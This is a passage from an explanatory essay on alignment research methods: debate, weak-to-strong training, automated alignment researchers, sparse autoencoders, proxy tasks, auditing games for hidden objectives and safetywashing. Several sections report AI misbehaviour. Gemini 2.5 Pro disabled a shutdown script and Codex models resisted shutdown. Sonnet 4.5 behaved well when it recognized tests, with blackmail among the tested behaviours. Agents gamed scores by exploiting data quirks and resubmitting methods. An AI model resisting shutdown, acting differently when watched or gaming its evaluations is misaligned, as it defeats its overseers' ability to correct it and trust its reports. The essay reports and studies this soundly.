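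People also have weaknesses that can't be tested with an information gap alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in an answer, language models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. This matters because people who are unsure of the answer need oversight methods most. However, a conversation with one model is closer to consultancy than to debate, and adding an opponent might make true claims more persuasive than false ones.

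A method also has to transfer to stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarizes 2025 research on four oversight games, which included debates, searches for backdoors in code and the party game Mafia. For a given difference in skill, debate gave the weaker side the best chance of successful oversight. In every game, that chance fell as the overseen system became stronger. This suggests that methods gradually become less effective as models approach the ability of the best people, which is consistent with Cotra's doubt that a method would fail suddenly once a model passed them.

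### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Sandwiching and debate are ways to improve supervisors' judgements. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead asked how much a strong model can learn from supervisors whose judgements stay flawed. Collin Burns had also led the work on truth probes.

The experiment has three steps. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes. They then fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This last score is called the strong ceiling. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

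performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small teacher model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. If it had copied its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, it would have scored 60% and recovered nothing. The measure leaves out the size of the gap. If the teacher scored 88% and the ceiling were 90%, a student scoring 89% would also recover half the gap, but would gain only one point.

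A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task. If a small teacher model labels medical claims as true or false and makes many random mistakes, truth may still be the pattern that best fits the labels and is easiest for the student to use. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because if the teacher labels every confident claim as true, the student may learn to recognize confidence instead. The truth probes that picked up Alice's opinion failed in much the same way.

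Burns and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task with models from the GPT-4 family, and looked for ways to improve on plain fine-tuning:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often over 50% for the largest students; about 25% with the smallest teacher | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers (nearly 80% with the smallest teacher) |
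| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
| Preferences between chatbot answers | About 10%; almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the preferences (10 to 20 points more) |

Students almost always did better than their teachers, so the basic effect holds across tasks, but none of the remedies worked consistently. Training through intermediate models helped a lot in chess, only slightly on language questions, and not at all on preferences in early trials. Encouraging confidence helped most when the student was far larger than its teacher, and hurt slightly when they were close in size. With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less of it in chess.

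A team that had studied only language questions would have reported that a simple change recovers most of the gap. That result would have been a poor guide to preferences, which matter more for alignment because RLHF depends on them. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They could reach this conclusion only because they had tried several tasks, as Cotra had recommended.

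The experiment's results probably look better than they should, for two reasons. First, the student models were trained on a great deal of human writing, which may have included the answers to similar questions, so the right answers were probably easy to draw out. Second, future models may be better at copying human mistakes than these students were at copying a small model's. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their teachers' errors less, but this may not hold when the teachers are people, because language models learn to predict what people write.

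Later research has extended the method to other tasks and found similar limits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) applied it to three simulated tasks for AI agents: online shopping, household chores and a science course. Students trained on a weak model's attempts again outperformed that model. On the science course, the best method also outperformed the model meant to set the upper limit on performance, so that limit depends on how the model was trained.

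The results for preferences are less encouraging. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that students trained on weak preference labels can do well on data like their training data but fail on other preference datasets. Testing a reward model only on familiar data would miss this problem. The paper proposes keeping the student's internal activity close to the original model's during fine-tuning, which improved results on the unfamiliar datasets.

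### Automated researchers

A computer can calculate the share of the gap recovered, so AI agents can try to increase it without waiting for people to judge their work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did this. Each copy had its own workspace, a suggested starting point and access to a forum where the agents shared results. They proposed methods, trained models and sent predictions to a server, which returned a score.

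The agents worked on preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Over the next five days, the agents worked a combined 800 hours and recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

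That score exaggerates how good the method is. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents never saw the correct answers but could submit unlimited attempts. Some of the gain may therefore have come from fitting the method to the test.

The results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to judging mathematical solutions and computer code, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, where the human researchers' methods had recovered about half as much. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. It relied heavily on the student's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Like debate, it worked only where the new task shared a feature it depended on.

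Transfer to a full-scale model was less successful. Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it trains its products with, and saw an improvement of half a point, which could easily be chance. The company's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task. If they are right, we can't tell from this experiment how the 0.97 method would have done. They thought the trial failed because Sonnet 4's initial preferences gave only a weak signal, and that a better way of asking for them might help.

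Anthropic concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. Hubinger had expected much the same from people told to "solve task X". Some agents even stopped using the teacher. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to pick it. On a coding task, another ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers disqualified these attempts. Because the mathematics and coding tasks were so easy to exploit, they used them only to test transfer. Anthropic suggested letting future agents test their ideas on several kinds of data while they work, which would make narrow tricks less rewarding. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that other fixes found by automated researchers still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

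One of the agents' methods recovered 0.93 of the gap partly by using Burns's earlier truth probes, an unexpected case of direct work on honesty helping with a practical task. To decide which of a probe's two groups of statements was true, the agent chose the labelling that agreed more often with the weak teacher. A teacher that is right only 60% of the time is good enough for that, if the two groups really do correspond to true and false. Combining the probes with imperfect supervision of a particular task made them more useful.

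### When no expert is better than the model

Sandwiching, as Cotra described it, needs experts who know more than the model, but few later experiments have used them. Bowman and colleagues used existing exam answers in place of experts and limited how long people could read. Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges, and Burns and colleagues replaced the human supervisors with a small model.

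These substitutes let researchers create a gap between supervisor and model however capable models become, by choosing a weaker supervisor or hiding more information from it. But researchers still need correct answers to score the result. As models improve, fewer tasks will both have reliable answers and be difficult in ways that resemble what people will face. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the tasks that need such oversight are, by definition, hard for people to evaluate, so it is also hard to verify that an oversight method works.

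Dividing a task into parts may not remove the need for experts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers don't share. That question may be a small part of a safety assessment, but specialists could still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole assessment. If they do disagree, researchers have no agreed standard, as with Steiner's moral questions, even with plenty of experts available.

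Mathematics should be an easier case. Mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a proof, and people can often check a proof they couldn't have found themselves. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Many of the problems had been open for years, so there were no known answers to compare with the model's.

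OpenAI supplied some of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For these, a program checks the proof in place of an expert, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about and decide whether the result is new and important.

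Humans need to check the remaining proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results might contain errors, and Techno-Science reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Expert review of a major result usually takes months or years, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

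If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of those results have no Lean version. If checking each one takes two specialists a month, checking them all would take roughly 432 months, or 36 years, of one person's work. The results took the model under a month of computing, at three hours each. Mathematicians can share the checking, but few people may be qualified to check any one proof, and they have their own research to do.

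Since there are so few experts, knowing how a result was produced can help them decide what to check first. A group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of computing power and summaries of some of the model's reasoning but, according to IBTimes Australia, not the prompts.

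Formal proofs could also replace the experts in a new kind of sandwiching experiment. Researchers could give mathematicians from other fields a set of manuscripts and AI assistance, but not the Lean versions, and ask them which proofs are sound. Researchers could then use Lean to check the answers, without needing anyone who is a better mathematician than the model. The set would have to include faulty proofs, and the model's failed attempts at other problems might be a good source if OpenAI released them.

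Such an experiment would test people who lack skill, whom debate has helped least so far. It would not show whether the same assistance works for medical advice, where no program can check the reasoning and researchers may have to wait to see which patients recover.

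## Using practical tasks to measure progress

Cotra wanted researchers to take on hard tasks because she expected them to learn from the attempt. Researchers can also use a task just to check whether a method they developed for other reasons works. Suppose the truthfulness team thinks it has found the part of GPT-3's internal activity that represents what the model knows about drugs. The team can test this by using that activity to pick out the wrong ones among the model's answers to 500 medical questions. If asking the model "Are you sure?" picks out just as many, the discovery is less useful than it seemed. The team needs medical questions with known answers for this test, but it doesn't have to build an adviser, and it can switch to legal questions the following week.

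Using tasks this way is compatible with Hubinger's view. His claim was about which goal is more likely to lead researchers to insights, and a team that aims at truthfulness can still test its ideas on medical tasks. Such tests even support his argument, because they can show the team which of its quick trials succeeded.

For years, many interpretability researchers judged their methods mainly by measures that only made sense within interpretability, and some of them later concluded that they had learned less than they thought.

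### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, x, and a single number in the list rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to rebuild the list from a few meaningful parts:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

Each d is a direction that the SAE learns in training, c is a constant, and each z, called a latent, measures how strongly its direction is present. In one version used at Google DeepMind, training minimizes

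‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that are not zero)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second pushes the SAE to use few latents, and λ sets how strongly. Researchers hoped that each latent would then correspond to a concept a person could recognize, such as a question mark or a threat of violence.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) looks back on the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team found designs that achieved a lower error with the same number of active latents, but didn't know how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. They also had no list of the model's true concepts to compare the latents with.

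Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. In March 2025, they reported using SAEs to detect when a user of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, was asking for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different disguises. Some harmful requests were hidden inside role-play, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

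The baseline was a linear probe applied directly to the model's internal activity. Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on familiar kinds of request. They thought a probe limited to a few latents might do better on new kinds, because it would be less able to fit accidental features of the training examples. An AUROC of 1 means a probe scored every harmful request as more suspicious than every harmless one.

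| What the probe reads | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity (linear probe) | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| A single latent | Could not fit the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| The SAE's full reconstruction, x̂ | About 0.002 below the linear probe | About 0.05 below the linear probe |

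The last row shows that the reconstruction kept almost everything that mattered for familiar requests but lost information that the probe needed for new ones. The team needed the task to find this out, because they could not have learned it from the reconstruction error alone. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped the probes that used latents, but closed only about half the gap.

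SAEs did help find flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the table slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. It also found that SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

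The reason SAEs failed at detecting harmful requests is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues weren't sure an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. They wouldn't have changed direction because of one poor result, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods should be easier to find. It moved most of its effort to other work and kept SAEs as one tool among several.

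*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested the question more directly, using artificial data made from features that the researchers knew in advance. In the version presented at a 2026 conference, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The experiment could expose this weakness without a practical task because the researchers knew the right answers, but real models may be organized differently from artificial data.

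### Proxy tasks

By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had given up its aim of fully reverse-engineering a network. It now recommends that each project start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make AGI safe, and a proxy task that tracks progress towards it on present-day models. Researchers should judge a proxy task by whether success at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. The team also recommends trying simple methods, such as prompting, before complicated ones.

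The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with this model. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a vector representing awareness of being tested by comparing the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

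The model's true rate could be higher than 8%, because steering removed only part of the awareness. It could also be lower, because the vector might contain something related to bad behaviour and so cause some of what the researchers observed. Google DeepMind doubted that this had happened but considered it important to check.

The example also shows how easy it is to misuse a proxy task. If researchers picked the vector that produced the most misalignment, they would probably get one that itself causes misalignment. Lindsey therefore thought they should select vectors by how well they suppress awareness of the test, without considering the rate of misalignment. In practice, several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours being tested for, and the team had to explore further. A team that keeps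 exploring until blackmail appears risks selecting for it after all.

No customer would pay for a model that is worse at recognizing tests, so this is very different from building a medical adviser. Google DeepMind distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, whose goal is real-world use. Most of the team's proxy tasks are direct work in Hubinger's sense. It added the North Star because it thought ordinary downstream tasks could lead to true but unimportant findings.

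In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes prevented this by disabling a script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, rather than trying to preserve itself. They tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the mathematics, and Gemini then always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

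A proxy task can provide insight as well as a check on progress, because working on it can lead to a new method. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they found that they could remove the internal activity associated with an unwanted concept during fine-tuning. The method could also prevent emergent misalignment. The precisely defined task probably helped them give up on bad ideas quickly, which Hubinger would favor.

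### Auditing games

Some proxy tasks directly test how well researchers understand a model. In an auditing game, one group of researchers fine-tunes a model to have a hidden objective, and a second group, which doesn't know the objective, tries to discover it. Sam Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Google DeepMind uses the game to answer the concern that measurable tasks are too narrow for interpretability, since the second group succeeds only if it learns something about what is going on inside the model.

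An auditing game is clearly direct work, because its purpose is to find out what a model is trying to do. It resembles sandwiching in the same way the experiments with planted secrets did. Google DeepMind suggests making such tasks harder by having researchers agree to show a model's outputs only to a weaker model and not read them themselves. This would imitate a future in which people can't interpret what a superhuman system produces.

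SAEs also look more useful in auditing games than in detecting harmful requests. Researchers trying to detect harmful requests know what they are looking for and can collect examples, so a linear probe is hard to beat. Auditors don't know what they are looking for, and SAEs have helped researchers extract a hidden goal. A team that tested SAEs on only one of these tasks might have discarded them completely after the harmful requests or overrated them after the auditing games.

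In the 2025 game, the auditors received a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious because they had been used to plant the objective. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search through documents. This is an important limitation, because if a model acquired a hidden goal during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

### When the measure and the goal part ways

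Google DeepMind accepts that a proxy task can stop tracking its goal, especially once researchers try hard to do well on it. Its example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss a model that plans its deception more carefully. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could differ, test on new kinds of data, and change the proxy when necessary.

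This remedy works only if somebody notices the problem. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 had drifted from measuring alignment to measuring awareness of being tested, and a sudden fall to 0% in the measured rate of misaligned behavior was a strong hint. If the rate had fallen from 10% to 7% for the same reason, researchers might have mistaken the change for ordinary progress.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before developing their theories. If they had considered only plans that might prove useful within ten years, they might never have started. The commenter also worried that a project to stop models from acting differently in tests could turn into a project to produce evidence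 that persuades politicians. The first objection applies to both Hubinger and Cotra, because they choose projects for their likely contribution to alignment.

Google DeepMind had anticipated a similar objection in its post. It accepted that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it thought too many already did, because they enjoy it, and an additional researcher would usually achieve more with a proxy task. It advised those who explore freely to stop after a set time, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that could confirm their findings. Another commenter argued that most progress in the world comes from small improvements.

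Lindsey's experience supports a compromise. He finds measurable tasks useful for confirming a result but not very helpful before that. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They had nothing to measure until they found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent the character. They could then test, for example, whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. If they had insisted on a proxy task from the start, the project might have gone nowhere. However, Lindsey's team is often among the first to study a new model's internals, so it has a better chance than most researchers of stumbling on something interesting. We also hear less about explorations that found nothing.

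### Safety scores that follow general ability

Even a carefully designed test may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this by comparing models' results on safety benchmarks with their results on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, reasoning and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

They put the ability scores of 26 chat models in a table, B, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then found the single weighting of the tests, PC₁, that best captured how the models differed:

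capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the rank correlation is 90%.

| Test of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
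|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (another model grades answers) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (users vote between two models) | 62.1% | 61.5% |

The average correlation between tests of general ability was 67.5%, so these two alignment tests were about as closely related to ability as the ability tests were to one another. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on such tests as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". They also found it difficult to predict from argument alone which safety benchmarks would be independent of ability, and recommended that researchers calculate the correlation for every new one.

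The medical team has particular reason to worry if it measures its progress with medical exams, because Ren and colleagues counted such exams as a test of ability. Cotra's rule against counting improvements from a larger model helps to avoid this problem, as does a test like MASK, which separates honesty from knowledge.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for testing a method. The correlation describes differences between models, whereas a researcher testing a method usually compares the same model before and after training. If the model's honesty score rises and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge stay the same, greater ability is an unlikely explanation. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures anything worthwhile, as Ren and colleagues pointed out, because a test that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation close to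 zero.

### Automating the search for better scores

Once researchers have a trustworthy score, they can let AI systems look for ways to improve it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and saw how each method scored on three to five benchmarks. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not train on the benchmarks' questions or on answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

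For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which is lower than the ordinary average when the results are uneven. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the overall score is zero.

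| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
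| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the failures had different benchmarks and the researchers used several small models. But for all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, so the improvements were not just tricks for particular tests. The selected methods also usually reduced the problem in simulated conversations where another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Agents given only one benchmark to improve did not find methods that generalized, which is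 good evidence for using several measures of the same failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

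The contest favored the agents, which could repeatedly see how an idea scored and improve it, while the human researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck played a larger part. If all methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 would score about 13 points above its true level on average, and the best of six about 6 points above. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, compared with 20% for the humans, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues did not treat the contest as a direct comparison, and suggested that people could choose the benchmarks and refine whatever the agents find.

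They also tried the approach on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, while the released version had closed 72%. But the researchers judged Sonnet 5 by the same score it was working to improve, and that score covered only the ten failures. Anthropic's full training presumably had to deal with many others.

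A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warned that a model that optimized harder for a high score might manipulate the tests or hide what it was doing.

### Does cheap research favour what can be scored?

All ten failures concern general properties of a model, so Hubinger could count this work as direct. But Chen and colleagues chose them partly because public benchmarks already existed, and contrasted them with harder problems such as getting a model to reveal its latent knowledge. For deception, they mention MASK, which tests only facts that people can check. Cotra's worry about easy errors therefore applies to automated researchers too.

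The difference in price makes this bias stronger. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. If agents can work only on problems that have a score, those problems will seem much better value, even if other problems matter more.

The agents also made little use of their freedom to explore. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published technique. The researchers required two additional agents to propose more novel methods. These did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the simulated conversations one did much better and the other did worse.

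Researchers can make some hard problems scorable, as they did with the supervision of stronger models. Chen and colleagues proposed a tool that would build a test from a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure. Someone would still have to notice the failure first. Progress would also be slow on failures that appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, since each attempted fix might take just as long to test. Chen and colleagues feared that alignment research would then advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

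This would change how the truthfulness team spends its time. In a couple of days, agents could try 150 ways to stop a model from sounding too sure of its medical answers, using questions that doctors have already answered. The team would still have to work out how to test the model on questions that no doctor can answer.
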